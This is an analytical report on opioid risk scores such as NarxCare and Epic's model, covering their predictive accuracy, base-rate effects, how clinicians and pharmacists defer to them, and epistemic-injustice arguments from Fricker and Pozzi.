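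Base rates explain most of the gap. About 1 percent of the California patients and about 11 percent of the patients in the claims data had the outcome, while the company's precision of 0.75 requires a base rate of 50 percent. With the company's sensitivity and specificity, precision would be 0.03 at a base rate of 1 percent and 0.27 at 11 percent. Wang and colleagues did not make this calculation, but they discuss how rare the outcomes are and tried to compensate by rebalancing the training data. Rebalancing can help a model learn, but it does not make the outcome more common among the patients used to test it.

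The study's supplementary tables, *Comparison of NarxCare® Baseline Predictive Features with Reconstructed Feature Sets*, list exact patient counts and the sensitivity and specificity of every model, which allows a closer check. The table below covers the logistic regressions that used only the features the company lists. The expected precision and the half-and-half precision are again calculated from the formula, not reported by Wang and colleagues.

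| Data | Patients with the outcome | Precision expected from the company's sensitivity and specificity | Precision of the rebuilt model | Rebuilt model's precision if half the patients had the outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California PDMP | 0.8% | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.68 |
| Insurance claims | 10.4% | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.69 |

These models would therefore have come fairly close to the company's 0.75 on an evenly split sample. The most precise model, a neural network with a precision of 0.32 on the claims data, would have reached 0.78.

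The rest of the gap is a difference in likelihood ratio, which is about 2.1 to 2.2 for the rebuilt logistic regressions and 3 for the company's model. Missing inputs may account for some of this difference. Two of the nine inputs to version 1 measure sedative doses, and the feature lists for the rebuilt models include neither. The claims data also lack pharmacy identifiers, so the rebuilt models could not count pharmacies, the input with the second-largest weight in the company's model.

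The low precision is therefore weak evidence that Bamboo Health hid something. It is better evidence that most flags are false in ordinary use, where the outcomes are rare. Wang and colleagues have a stronger case when they object that outsiders cannot inspect the real model to settle the question.

### Better models run into the same problem

Nearly all of the 12 overdose models that Tseregounis and Henry reviewed had low positive predictive values, even though many of them distinguished higher-risk patients from lower-risk ones well. Models that used only PDMP data tended to distinguish them less well than models that also used diagnoses and other clinical information. One model, by Dong and colleagues, had a very high positive predictive value. Its developers had selected their sample so that 9.1 percent of the patients had overdosed, which Tseregounis and Henry think largely explains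 the result.

Some researchers avoid the problem by not reporting the figure. *Development and validation of a risk-score model for opioid overdose*, a Korean study, used four comparison patients for each overdose. It explains that predictive values could not be calculated directly from such a sample because they depend on how common overdose is. Bamboo Health could have given the same warning about its 75 percent figure.

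Publishing the formula would not solve this either. *Evaluating the validity and performance of a modifiable prediction model* (Tseregounis, Shin and colleagues, 2026) tested a fully transparent model, built from California's PDMP, on patients in Kentucky. The model predicts which people who are new to opioids will still be taking them more than 90 days later. After a small adjustment, its predicted risks closely matched what happened, and it ranked patients by risk very well. The best of five new models trained on Kentucky's own data did only slightly better. Across all six models, between 15 and 19 percent of flagged patients went on to long-term use. About 3 percent of all the patients tested did so, which makes long-term use far more common than overdose, and it isn't necessarily a harm.

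Whether a low positive predictive value matters depends on what the clinician does next. Tseregounis and Henry see little problem with a tool that produces many false flags if a flag leads to educational material, an extra appointment or a prescription for naloxone, which reverses an opioid overdose. They think the same tool could be harmful if doctors use it to choose which patients' opioids to reduce. A flag that raises a patient's estimated risk from 0.3 to 1 percent may well justify naloxone, but it is a poor reason to stop treating the pain of the 99 in 100 flagged patients who would not have overdosed.

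### How the Epic score ranks well and flags badly

A risk tool can also miss most of the patients it is meant to find, as Epic's score did. In *External validation of Epic's Risk of Opioid Abuse and Overdose Model*, Stephanie Hooker and colleagues followed 704,764 primary care patients in three health systems, all with no diagnosis of opioid use disorder at the start. Over the next 12 months, 2,362 of them (0.3 percent) received that diagnosis or had an opioid overdose. The score had flagged 185 of these patients, a sensitivity of just under 8 percent.

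According to Anson, in *Researchers Say Opioid Risk Tool Has 'Too Many False Alarms'*, the score flagged 2,665 patients. Of these, 185, or 6.9 percent, had a recorded overdose or diagnosis during the year. The flag was still informative, since flagged patients had about 20 times the average risk, but the score missed 92 percent of the patients who had a recorded overdose or diagnosis.

The score missed 92.2 percent of events, which Anson reports as a "false positive rate of 92.2%". The false positive rate usually means the share of people without an event whom the score flagged, and that was only about 0.35 percent. Anson also notes that the score was right for 99.7 percent of the patients it rated low risk, but rating every patient low risk would also have been right 99.7 percent of the time.

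Hooker and colleagues nevertheless describe the score's discrimination, its ability to rank patients, as excellent. They measured it with the c-statistic, which was 0.815. About 81.5 percent of the time, a randomly chosen patient who went on to have an event will have a higher score than one who did not. Chance alone would give 50 percent, and a perfect ranking 100.

The c-statistic measures how well a score ranks patients overall, while a flag depends on a single threshold. Epic's threshold was so high that fewer than four patients in a thousand scored above it. Most of the people who later had an event could therefore rank well above average and still not be flagged.

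A rough calculation, not part of the study, suggests that the strict cut-off is enough to explain the low sensitivity. If the scores of patients with and without an event follow bell curves of equal width, a c-statistic of 0.815 and a cut-off as strict as Epic's would produce a sensitivity of about 7.7 percent. Hooker and colleagues found 7.8 percent. Lowering the cut-off until it flagged a fifth of the patients without an event would catch about two-thirds of the events. It would also flag some 142,000 patients, of whom only about 1 in 90 would have an event.

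Military doctors have faced the same trade-off. *Evaluation of an Opioid Overdose Composite Risk Score Cutoff* compares two versions of an overdose index in active-duty service members. Their c-statistics were almost identical, at 0.77 and 0.78. The version with the cut-off chosen by the Department of Defense identified 22 of 95 serious events, while the version with a cut-off set for this younger population identified 53.

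Epic's score was also poorly calibrated, meaning its predicted risks did not match the rates at which events occurred. It underestimated the risk of patients who went on to have an event, so some of them would fall below a fixed cut-off. The age of the training data may be part of the problem. Nicole Fitzgerald, a researcher at Columbia University, told Filter that the data came from 2015 to 2018, and that opioids and the ways people use them have changed a great deal since then.

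Filter reports that Epic's designers expected most flags to be false, with only one in ten flagged patients having an event, so the 6.9 percent that Hooker and colleagues found is not drastically worse than planned. Hooker told Filter that she thinks the tool produces too many false alarms for clinical practice, and that she finds the missed cases particularly worrying.

She also objects to the combined outcome. Because a diagnosis of opioid use disorder counts as an event, the model has to exclude everyone who already has the diagnosis, and many of those people are at high risk of overdose. Lynn Webster, who wrote the Opioid Risk Tool, tells Anson that some patients with no disorder overdose while taking their medicine exactly as prescribed, so a doctor can learn little from a single score for both problems about which one to look for.

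Some of the flags counted as false may have been correct. Clinicians do not record all the misuse they recognize, so a few flagged patients could have had the disorder without a diagnosis. Others might have avoided an overdose because someone acted on the flag. Neither possibility is likely to raise the share of correct flags from 7 percent to more than half.

### Scores checked against patients' answers

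Opioid misuse is much more common than overdose. In earlier pharmacy studies by Cochran, Brown and colleagues, 20 to 40 percent of patients who picked up opioids were misusing them, meaning they did not take them as prescribed (*CTN-0138*, 2024). A flag for misuse should therefore be right more often than a flag for overdose, and the best-known test of the Narx Score supports this.

Gerald Cochran and colleagues published that test in 2021. They recruited 1,523 people collecting opioids at 19 Kroger pharmacies in Ohio and Indiana, and compared each person's narcotic score with their result on ASSIST, a World Health Organization questionnaire. ASSIST asks people about their use of alcohol, tobacco and drugs and sorts them into low, moderate and high risk. The researchers used machine learning to find the narcotic score cut-offs that best matched those groups.

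| | Questionnaire: moderate or high risk | Questionnaire: low risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Narcotic score: moderate or high risk | 32.3% | 17.2% |
| Narcotic score: low risk | 13.4% | 37% |

The score and the questionnaire agreed about 69 percent of the time. These shares give a sensitivity of 71 percent, a specificity of 68 percent and a likelihood ratio of 2.2. This makes a high score a weaker signal than in the results Bamboo Health first reported for the Overdose Risk Score. Its positive predictive value is still 65 percent because 46 percent of these patients were at moderate or high risk by their own answers.

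The 17.2 percent whom the score rated too high had about three times other patients' odds of reporting a disability. They also reported worse general health and pain that was more severe or interfered more with their lives. This fits the formula, since seriously ill patients tend to receive larger doses and see more doctors.

When the researchers asked patients about these risks, the other 13.4 percent, whom the score rated too low, were more likely to report a previous overdose or use of other substances. For some substances, the odds were more than 12 times as high.

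Cochran and colleagues concluded that the score could be a useful first screen and gave its accuracy as 86.5 percent. That figure combines the 69 percent of patients on whom the two measures agreed with the 17.2 percent who were false positives. They included the false positives because these patients needed help too, since many had unmanaged pain. That argument is defensible if a flag leads a pharmacist to ask about pain. If the pharmacist refuses the prescription instead, these patients count as errors, and they lose treatment despite having the most pain.

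The promotional summary, Bamboo Health's *Peer-Reviewed Study Supports NarxCare as Effective Patient Screening Solution for Opioid Risk* (2022), mentions neither group of errors but calls the questionnaire the "gold standard". So the company's main evidence for the Narx Score is that it partly agrees with what patients report about themselves. A clinician who cites the score as proof that a patient is lying about her opioid use is overruling self-report with a less trusted measure.

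Although people may be franker with a researcher than with a pharmacist who can turn them away, some of the 17.2 percent may have hidden misuse even from the researchers. The study cannot show how many did. But concealment would not obviously explain why this group had so much more disability and pain.

In Cochran and colleagues' follow-up trial, planned for 80 Ohio pharmacies, when the score flags a patient, the pharmacist first asks the questionnaire's questions about prescription opioids. If the answers indicate low risk, the pharmacist then asks about pain.

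The database performed worse in an Australian comparison. Picco, Jung and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Prescription-Opioid-Related Risks Using Prescription Drug Monitoring Programs' Algorithms*, studied 119 people who regularly took prescribed opioids. The patients filled in a 12-item questionnaire on severe pain despite treatment, symptoms of opioid use disorder, depression and risky drinking. The researchers then used pharmacy records to work out who would have triggered an alert in Victoria's monitoring system for a high or medium dose or a dangerous combination of drugs.

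Of the 46 patients who would have triggered an alert, 37 (80 percent) had at least one of the four problems, compared with 57 of the 73 who would not have (78 percent). For symptoms of opioid use disorder alone, the rate was slightly lower among patients who would have triggered an alert (12 of 46, or 26 percent) than among those who would not have (25 of 73, or 34 percent), though a difference that small could easily be chance.

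The sample was small, and Victoria's alerts are simple rules about doses and drug combinations, so the result does not apply directly to NarxCare. Dose alerts are also not designed to detect severe pain or depression. Still, Picco and colleagues found the same kind of patient as the Kroger study did. Of the 16 people who would have triggered the alert for the highest doses, 12 reported severe pain despite the opioids they were taking.

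## Why clinicians follow a score that may be wrong

Bamboo Health advises that nobody should use its NarxCare scores as the "sole justification" for providing or refusing a medicine. Pozzi (2023), who quotes this advice in *Automated opioid risk scores*, argues that everyday practice contradicts it.

Some clinicians follow a score that may be wrong because they believe it. Others doubt it but fear what could happen to them if they ignore it and the patient comes to harm. A patient whose doctor believes the score may be able to change the doctor's mind, for example with a letter explaining that her 15 prescribers all work at one clinic. If the doctor already believes her but fears an investigation, the letter will help only if it also protects the doctor.

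### Clinicians who believe the score

Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated advice and discount information that contradicts it. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026) traces the term to Mosier and colleagues, who distinguished errors of commission from errors of omission. An error of commission is giving up a correct judgment because of a wrong automated cue, and an error of omission is missing a problem because the automation did not flag it.

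Suppose a doctor examines a woman with endometriosis, decides that she needs an opioid, and then changes his mind because her narcotic score is 650. If his original judgment was right, he has made an error of commission. If he instead sees a score of 150 and doesn't ask whether she has ever overdosed, he may be making an error of omission. Patients have little reason to complain about omissions, because a low score helps them get the medicine they asked for. But omissions can be fatal, since many people who die of an overdose had low scores.

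Much of the early evidence comes from radiology. In a 2023 experiment that Roy and colleagues describe, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on the standard breast imaging scale. The radiologists also saw a suggested rating, supposedly from AI, which was deliberately wrong for 12 of 40 mammograms. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 79.7 percent of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8 percent of the time when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figure fell from 82.3 to 45.5 percent.

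In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, which they were free to ignore. For half the physicians, the researchers had put errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. About 70 percent of the physicians consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

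Three assessors graded the answers without knowing which physicians had received flawed recommendations. Physicians with error-free recommendations scored 84.9 percent on average, and those with flawed ones scored 73.3 percent. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5 percent of cases in the error-free group and 76.1 percent in the other group.

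The errors probably reduced performance more than these averages suggest, because three of the six cases had none. If both groups did equally well on those three, the raw gap of 11.6 points must come from a gap of about 23 points on the other three.

But the trial had no group that worked without AI. Physicians who received a wrong recommendation also went without a right one, so part of the gap may come from missing good advice rather than from being misled. The same objection applies to the mammography results, but it is less convincing there because very experienced radiologists would probably not have misrated more than half the mammograms if they had ignored the suggestions.

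Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object to the term "automation bias." They argue that wrong information misleads doctors whatever its source, so these results need not reflect special deference to machines. An experiment by Gaube and colleagues supports their argument. Gaube's team gave clinicians advice written by people but labeled some of it as coming from AI. Wrong advice made the clinicians significantly less accurate whichever label it carried.

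The objection is a good one. If doctors can be misled by any source, they can also be misled by a patient who conceals her other prescriptions, so the experiments do not establish that clinicians trust scores too much compared with people. None of the experiments included a patient who contradicted the advice, whereas a doctor whose patient disputes a high Narx Score must decide whether to discount the score or the patient.

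A wrong score reaches further than one colleague's wrong opinion because the surgeon, the gynecologist and the pharmacist may all see it. Each may then take the others' caution as independent confirmation that the score is right.

Experimental findings also conflict on how common automation bias is. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) reviews 37 studies of people using AI assistance. Many researchers have found that people accept AI recommendations over their own judgment, but others have found little or no sign of this, and the results conflict even for experts working in their own field. Ziadeh and Knoche complain that too many studies use tasks without a realistic context and too few test the system's intended users. The evidence is therefore weakest for experts doing realistic work, such as a pain specialist deciding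 whether to renew a prescription.

Expertise does not always protect clinicians from bad automated advice. In a study by Povyakalo and colleagues, software that marked suspicious areas on mammograms raised sensitivity by 0.016 among the least discriminating readers but lowered it by 0.145 among the six most discriminating. Clinicians with good judgment have more accuracy to lose when they defer to a less accurate tool.

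### How often prescribers ignore alerts

In ordinary practice, prescribers override most automated warnings about controlled drugs. *Impact of clinical decision support on controlled substance prescribing* analyzed 555,626 alerts, triggered by events such as an early refill or a positive drug test. The alerts influenced the prescriber's decision 18.1 percent of the time overall and 15.7 percent for opioids. The rate was about 11 percent in emergency medicine and 12 percent in pain specialties, but almost 25 percent among cancer prescribers.

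These figures are evidence that clinicians don't automatically do what software suggests. But the clinicians who overrode an alert may not have weighed it carefully, since some may have already known the information in it and others may have been tired of pop-ups. An alert is also easier to dismiss than a score that stays at the top of a patient's record.

Alerts had more influence when a patient had more risk factors. This is sensible if the risk factors are independent, but several of NarxCare's warnings can stem from a single fact, such as how a clinic is staffed.

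Only 2.3 percent of prescribers responded to a naloxone alert by prescribing naloxone, one of the safest steps available. The argument that false flags do little harm if they lead to naloxone therefore depends on a response that clinicians seldom make.

Believing the database over the patient is often reasonable. *State laws and policies to reduce opioid-related harm*, which is based on interviews in ten US states, quotes a practitioner who would have vouched for one patient's behavior and "was shocked when I checked the PDMP". A doctor who has had that experience has good reason to check the next patient's account. But the practitioner was checking a record of prescriptions, which a doctor and patient can go through line by line, as they cannot with a three-digit score.

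### Clinicians who doubt the score but fear ignoring it

Bobby Mukkamala, an ear, nose and throat surgeon in Michigan, led the American Medical Association's task force on substance use and pain. Before prescribing opioids to a patient after surgery, he saw that NarxCare rated the patient's risk as elevated. He looked more closely at the patient's history and found no real reason for concern, according to *Say Hello to Your Addiction Risk Score* (The New York Times, 2024), an opinion piece by Maia Szalavitz, who also wrote the Wired story about Kathryn. The article adds that many clinicians lack his knowledge and confidence and fear being charged with overprescribing.

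The most detailed research on this fear is *Vigilant Algorithms and the Contagion of Risk in Automated Opioid Risk Assessment* (2026), an ethnography of NarxCare in *Sociology of Health & Illness*. The researchers interviewed clinicians, observed clinics, worked through the software's screens and analyzed documents. They found that NarxCare presents its scores as authoritative but gives clinicians no way to examine them, and that a single number had come to stand for concerns about overdose, legal liability and harm to society.

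The formulas contain nothing about liability, so clinicians combine it with the other risks when they interpret the score. A doctor who sees a score of 650 may worry that the patient will stop breathing, that a lawyer will ask about the prescription, or that someone else will take the pills. She cannot tell from the score which of these worries it supports, and a patient who addresses one may not resolve the others.

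The ethnographers call the next step contagion. Risk spreads from patients to their physicians, whose reputations and careers become tied to their patients' scores. A physician who takes on many patients with severe chronic pain will probably have many with high scores, however carefully she prescribes. This gives her a reason to avoid such patients even if she believes them.

Clinicians in the study responded by "refusing, anticipating, or domesticating the scores". Refusing means rejecting the score rather than the patient, much as Mukkamala did. A doctor might anticipate a score by considering how a new prescription will look in the record before writing it. A doctor might domesticate one by treating it as a prompt for a few extra questions. The researchers found that nobody could evade the scores entirely.

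They also found that NarxCare had not fully turned physicians into enforcers, because it unsettled their usual ways of judging safety. Pozzi's conclusion is stronger. She writes that physicians prescribe to flagged patients "at their own peril" and can lose their licenses if they become known as overprescribers. The ethnography is good evidence that clinicians feel this pressure, but interviews and observation cannot show how many prescriptions it changes.

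### What regulators and investigators can see

Clinicians have some grounds for their fear, because the PDMP they use to check on patients also lets others monitor prescribers. A PDMP report typically gives the prescriber's name, address, phone number and federal registration number, according to *Use of Pharmacotherapies in the Treatment of Alcohol Use Disorders*. Licensing boards, medical examiners and law enforcement officers investigating drug cases also use the data. Hussain and Bowker, who studied California's database, call it a "computerized law enforcement surveillance program" and describe a conflict between physicians and law enforcement about who has authority over drug use.

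In *Dosing Discrimination*, Oliva writes that the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) uses PDMP data to decide which prescribers and pharmacists to investigate. An investigation can lead to loss of permission to prescribe controlled drugs, arrest, or prison. Oliva therefore doubts that clinicians rely on risk scores voluntarily. The paper opens with a hypothetical Army veteran whose doctor, under investigation by the DEA, stops prescribing the hydrocodone that controls her bowel disease. Every other doctor the veteran approaches gives a different excuse for refusing her.

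Investigators don't need Narx Scores to review a doctor's prescribing, because they can look directly at the prescriptions. Ignoring a high score adds nothing to that record. But if the patient later overdoses, the doctor will find it harder to justify the prescription, because the warning was on her screen when she wrote it.

Insurers and government health programs also monitor prescribers. *From the Ivory Tower* (Atkinson, 2022), a presentation for pain clinicians, covers how health plans, state governments and the federal administrators of Medicare and Medicaid use data to review a clinician's practice. One of the presentation's stated aims is to help clinicians reduce "documented patient risk". A clinician could do that by treating patients more safely or by no longer treating those whose records look risky.

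### Whether the pressure changes what doctors do

*Prescription Drug Monitoring Program Reminder Emails, Program Use, and Prescribing* (Sacarny, Avilova and colleagues, 2025) found in a randomized trial that clinicians respond more to the law than to an appeal to patient care. The trial enrolled 7,872 physicians and physician assistants in Minnesota who prescribed controlled drugs but had no active account with the state's prescription monitoring database, or rarely or never searched it. A third received emails about their legal duty to use the database, a third received otherwise identical emails about its clinical benefits, and a third received neither.

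Within 60 days, 38.3 percent of the clinicians who received the legal emails had done what the email asked, such as opening an account or making a search, compared with 25.9 percent of those who received emails about clinical benefits and 11.8 percent of those who received no email. Measured against no email, the legal message had almost twice the effect of the clinical one.

Neither message changed the amount or quality of prescribing. This suggests that more checking does not by itself make doctors prescribe less, but the test was weak. The legal emails added only about 0.6 searches per clinician over the 60 days, and they asked clinicians to check the database, not to refuse anyone. The trial is therefore good evidence that legal pressure makes clinicians look patients up, but it is weak evidence on whether fear makes them turn patients away.

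Peer pressure may also lead clinicians to follow a score. *Design and Implementation of an Opioid Scorecard for Hospital System–Wide Peer Comparison* describes a hospital system that showed prescribers how their opioid prescribing compared with their colleagues'. In the division with the longest follow-up, opioid prescriptions fell by 1.6 percent a quarter, or about 6 percent a year. National opioid dispensing has recently declined at least as fast, so prescribing might well have fallen just as much without the scorecards.

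There is strong evidence that clinicians are watched and that many of them feel it, but much weaker evidence about how often this leads them to refuse a patient. Fear would be hard to measure because a doctor who refuses a patient out of fear can record the score as the reason, and the chart will look the same as if she had believed the score.

### Refusals after the doctor has agreed

A patient who convinces her doctor still has to convince a pharmacist. Under federal rules, a pharmacist who knowingly fills a prescription that has no legitimate medical purpose faces penalties, as does the doctor who wrote it. Pharmacists therefore decide for themselves, often without the patient's medical chart. The New York Times reports that several pharmacies have turned away the same patient, and that pharmacies repeatedly rejected one high-scoring man's prescription for addiction treatment.

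The best experiment on pharmacists' decisions comes from Australia, where monitoring systems show colored alerts instead of scores. Picco, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *What influences Australian pharmacists' decisions to supply opioids?*, asked 598 pharmacists to read up to six short descriptions of patients with opioid prescriptions and rate how likely they were to supply each prescription, from 0 (not at all likely) to 10 (extremely likely). The researchers randomly varied eight details in the descriptions so they could estimate the effect of each one separately. The table lists some of the results.

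| Detail in the description | Compared with | Change in rating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Red alert for multiple prescribers | Green alert (no risk found) | −3.79 |
| Red alert for high dose | Green alert (no risk found) | −2.76 |
| Also takes diazepam, a benzodiazepine | No benzodiazepine | −0.48 |
| Unemployed | Employed | −0.42 |
| Major depression | No other chronic condition | −0.30 |
| Oxycodone, 80 mg a day | Oxycodone, 20 mg a day | −0.26 |
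| Regular customer | New customer | +0.25 |

An alert about a high dose affected pharmacists more than ten times as much as a high dose written on the prescription. Raising the dose from 20 to 80 milligrams of oxycodone a day (30 to 120 MME) made less difference than describing the patient as unemployed. Pharmacists had some reason to give the alert more weight, because it accounts for other medicines supplied in the past 90 days and so can add information. But a tenfold difference suggests that many of them reacted more to the alert itself than to the dose.

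Describing a patient as a regular customer offset only about one-fifteenth of the effect of a multiple-prescriber alert. This is discouraging for patients who hope a long relationship with a pharmacist will protect them, although a written description is a poor substitute for years of acquaintance.

The experiment cannot show whether a pharmacist gives a low rating because a red alert is convincing or because they fear having to explain why they ignored it.

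Picco and colleagues also asked the pharmacists how often they had refused a real prescription because of an alert in the past three months. The average was 14 to 16 percent of the time in Victoria, New South Wales and Queensland, and 3.5 percent in Western Australia. The medians were much lower, at 5 to 9 percent in the first three states and zero in Western Australia. A minority of pharmacists therefore refused far more often than the rest, so a patient's chance of getting her medicine may depend on which pharmacy she uses.

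Legal duties do not fully explain the difference between states. Neither Western Australia nor New South Wales required pharmacists to check the database, but pharmacists in New South Wales refused about four times as often on average. Western Australia's system was newer, and its pharmacists may have seen fewer alerts or had more recent training in responding to them.

An insurer can also block a prescription that the doctor and pharmacist both support, by refusing to pay for it or requiring its own approval first. It can base this decision on its own claims records, without a Narx Score. A patient who can afford to may then pay cash, but a pharmacist may see that as a warning sign too.

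### Hiding the check, or confronting the patient

Patients can correct a mistake only if someone tells them about it. *Clinical Styles and Practice Policies* (Hildebran, Leichtling and colleagues, 2016) describes interviews with 33 Oregon clinicians who routinely used the state's database. Some shared worrying results with the patient. Others questioned the patient without revealing that they had checked, and some avoided the conversation.

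In focus groups and interviews with 35 clinicians from nine states, some participants said that when they confronted patients with what they had found, the patients often responded with anger or denial. A patient who has hidden a prescription may react that way, but so may a patient whose record is wrong. A clinician who already believes the database could take either anger or denial as confirmation that the record is right.

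Questioning a patient without mentioning that her prescription records have been checked turns the conversation into a test. A doctor might ask whether anyone else has prescribed her opioids in the past year while looking at a list of three other prescribers. If she forgets the dentist who once gave her six tablets, she will appear to be lying. If Kathryn's doctors had asked her that question, she probably would not have thought to mention her dogs' vets. A doctor who showed her the list could have asked about each entry.

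Clinicians have understandable reasons for not telling a patient what they have seen in her record. They may hope to learn whether she is candid before showing her the evidence, and an accusation can end a relationship that keeps her in care. But a patient who isn't told can't correct a mistake in the record or in how the doctor reads it.

*Healthcare consumers' perceptions and experiences of an Australian prescription drug monitoring program*, a survey about the New South Wales database, found that most respondents had never heard of it. Only four said they had discussed it or its findings with a health practitioner. Most respondents also felt that it had made little difference to their care, although those who wrote comments mostly described bad experiences, including stigma and trouble getting treatment. Patients who don't know about a check can't say whether it affected them, so the survey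 may underestimate the database's effects.

Hildebran and colleagues found that office policies could make these conversations easier. When a practice checks every patient, the check seems less like an accusation. Some policies also gave clinicians a reason not to prescribe in certain circumstances, so a doctor could point to a rule instead of defending a personal judgment.

In the Rockefeller Foundation's *Daniel Wolfe on the Dangers of Algorithmic Prescriptions*, Wolfe says that many doctors use NarxCare's score as a pretext for reducing or stopping pain medicine. This is his opinion rather than a measurement, but it suggests that some refusals come from neither belief in the score nor fear. A doctor who has already decided to stop prescribing may cite the score because that is easier than explaining the decision. In that case, correcting the score would remove the excuse without changing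 the doctor's mind.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have measured how an opioid risk score changes prescribing when the patient's account contradicts it. The Australian pharmacist experiment comes closest, but it used alerts rather than risk scores, and the researchers varied eight details, none of which was an explanation from the patient.

*Responsible Prescribing of Opioids for Chronic Non-Cancer Pain* describes an earlier US trial that tested the effect of prescription records without a score. It involved 754 patients who had filled opioid prescriptions from at least three prescribers at three or more pharmacies within three months. The researchers randomly chose a group of these patients and sent each patient's claims records to the prescribers, with a letter on how to reduce risk. Over a year, opioid prescriptions fell by about 15 percent more in this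 group than in the comparison group, and the number of prescribers fell by about 24 percent more. Information about other prescriptions can therefore change what doctors do. The trial did not measure overdoses or other safety outcomes, so it could not show whether the patients were better off.

In surveys, some prescribers reduced their opioid prescribing after using a PDMP and others increased it. *Efficacy of interventions targeted at physician prescribers of opioids* summarizes a review in which 53 percent of 2,877 prescribers reduced their prescribing. In a set of studies covering 840 prescribers, 37 percent increased it. A clean record can reassure a hesitant doctor, so patients who have one may benefit from the check.

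Fewer studies examine how doctors prescribe after a risk score is introduced. *Implementation of Electronic Health Record Integration and Clinical Decision Support* (2024) followed five university-affiliated emergency departments as they introduced a direct link to the database, then a risk score, then an alert reminding doctors to check. Because the changes came in stages, researchers can separate the effect of the score from that of easier access. But the study measured rates of database use and prescribing, which do not show what happened when a patient disputed her score. McElfresh and colleagues also found no study of how using the Overdose Risk Score affects patients.

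The missing experiment would not be hard to design. Researchers could show clinicians the same patient with a high or a low score, and with or without a plausible explanation for her prescriptions. They could measure how much the explanation reverses the drop in willingness to prescribe caused by a high score. To separate belief in the score from fear of regulators, they could assure half the clinicians that no regulator would question the decision. If the explanation restored willingness to prescribe only among those clinicians, the others would be following the score out of fear.

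## When a patient's account should count for more than the score

When a patient disputes her score, the clinician has to decide how much weight to give her account, which depends partly on what she is claiming. Patients make four kinds of claim: that they are in pain now, that they take their medicine in a certain way, that their record looks suspicious for an innocent reason, and that they will not overdose or become addicted. A patient can be the best authority on her own pain but a poor judge of her risk of overdose.

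### What patients are in a position to know

A patient's account has the most authority when she describes pain she feels now. *Testimonial injustice in medical machine learning* (Pozzi, 2023) contrasts a patient whose X-ray shows a broken bone with patients whose own reports are the main or only evidence of their symptoms, as is common in chronic pain. Such a patient can exaggerate or lie, but she can hardly be mistaken about whether she hurts. NarxCare has no data on pain, so a score of 650 does not contradict a patient's report that she is in agony. Her doctor can believe her and still decide that an opioid is the wrong treatment.

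She also knows more than anyone else about how she takes her medicine. A PDMP shows what the pharmacy dispensed, not whether she saved half the tablets or gave some to her brother. But she may misremember doses, and she could lose the prescription if she answers honestly. Cochran and colleagues found in their pharmacy study that many people do report risky use, at least to researchers. A doctor can also count the remaining tablets or order a urine test, though neither is conclusive.

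A patient's explanation of her record is different because other people can often check it. She may be the only person who would think to mention that her 15 prescribers share a clinic, or that some of the tablets were for her dog. Once she does, the clinic or the vet can confirm it. The doctor then doesn't have to judge whether she seems honest, and an invented story will probably be found out.

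A patient's account is least useful when she is predicting her own risk of overdose. She knows what she intends to do, but probably not how often people on her dose stop breathing in their sleep. She can be sincere in saying "I would never overdose", but this tells the doctor very little. What she can report about her past, such as an earlier overdose, is much more useful.

The score is also a poor predictor of future risk, so it shouldn't automatically override the patient's account. Even a more accurate score would not settle how much risk is worth taking for how much pain relief. The patient has a say in that because it is a choice about her own life.

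### Fricker on being wronged as a knower

The philosopher Miranda Fricker coined the term "epistemic injustice" for wrongs that people suffer as knowers. Fricker (2007), in *Testimonial Injustice*, starts from a hearer's obligation to give a speaker as much credibility as the evidence of the speaker's truthfulness supports. Testimonial injustice occurs when prejudice makes the hearer give the speaker less.

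Fricker's main example is Tom Robinson in Harper Lee's novel *To Kill a Mockingbird*, a black man on trial in Alabama in 1935 for raping a white girl. His lawyer shows that the attacker led with his left fist and that Robinson's left arm is disabled. The all-white jury convicts him anyway. Fricker stresses that the jurors sincerely believe he is guilty, because their prejudice has distorted their judgment of him as a witness.

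For Fricker, a mistake about credibility is not a testimonial injustice unless it involves prejudice. She imagines an ethicist who looks up a fellow ethicist online, mistakes him for a medical doctor and gives too little weight to his views on moral philosophy. This is an innocent error. Even if the ethicist had searched carelessly, Fricker would call the mistake stupid, but not an injustice.

Fricker is most concerned with injustices caused by prejudices that follow a person through many areas of life, such as work, education and the courts. She calls these injustices systematic. In *Think Interview*, Fricker and Law discuss a black woman who says she has chronic pain but isn't taken seriously because of how her listeners see black women. Sometimes prejudice keeps people from even asking someone what she knows, which Fricker calls pre-emptive testimonial injustice. A doctor may do this if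 he assumes that anyone with a high score would lie, and so never asks a patient about her 15 prescribers.

Hermeneutical injustice, the other kind Fricker describes, concerns interpretation. It affects people who cannot make an experience understood, to others or even to themselves, because their group has had too little part in shaping shared concepts, an exclusion Fricker calls hermeneutical marginalization. For instance, before doctors recognized postpartum depression, women who had it often felt ashamed of failing as mothers. In milder cases, a person understands her own experience, but someone she needs to convince lacks the concept to make sense of it. A patient who is physically dependent on Percocet but not addicted could have this problem with a pharmacist who doesn't know the difference.

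Fricker (2017), in *Evolving Concepts of Epistemic Injustice*, adds that neither kind is deliberate. Someone who believes a speaker but pretends not to commits a different wrong. Both kinds therefore exclude some of the worst refusals of opioids. A doctor who believes his patient but turns her away because he fears an investigation has not misjudged her credibility, and neither has one who uses the score as a pretext.

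### Pozzi's case against opioid risk scores

Giorgia Pozzi, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, argues in *Automated opioid risk scores* that NarxCare causes hermeneutical injustice. She sets three conditions for this. First, the software must have an "unwarranted epistemic privilege", meaning unjustified authority over what counts as knowledge and what important terms mean. Second, this authority must make it harder for patients and doctors to understand the situation and talk to each other. Third, the result must disadvantage people, particularly groups that already have little say.

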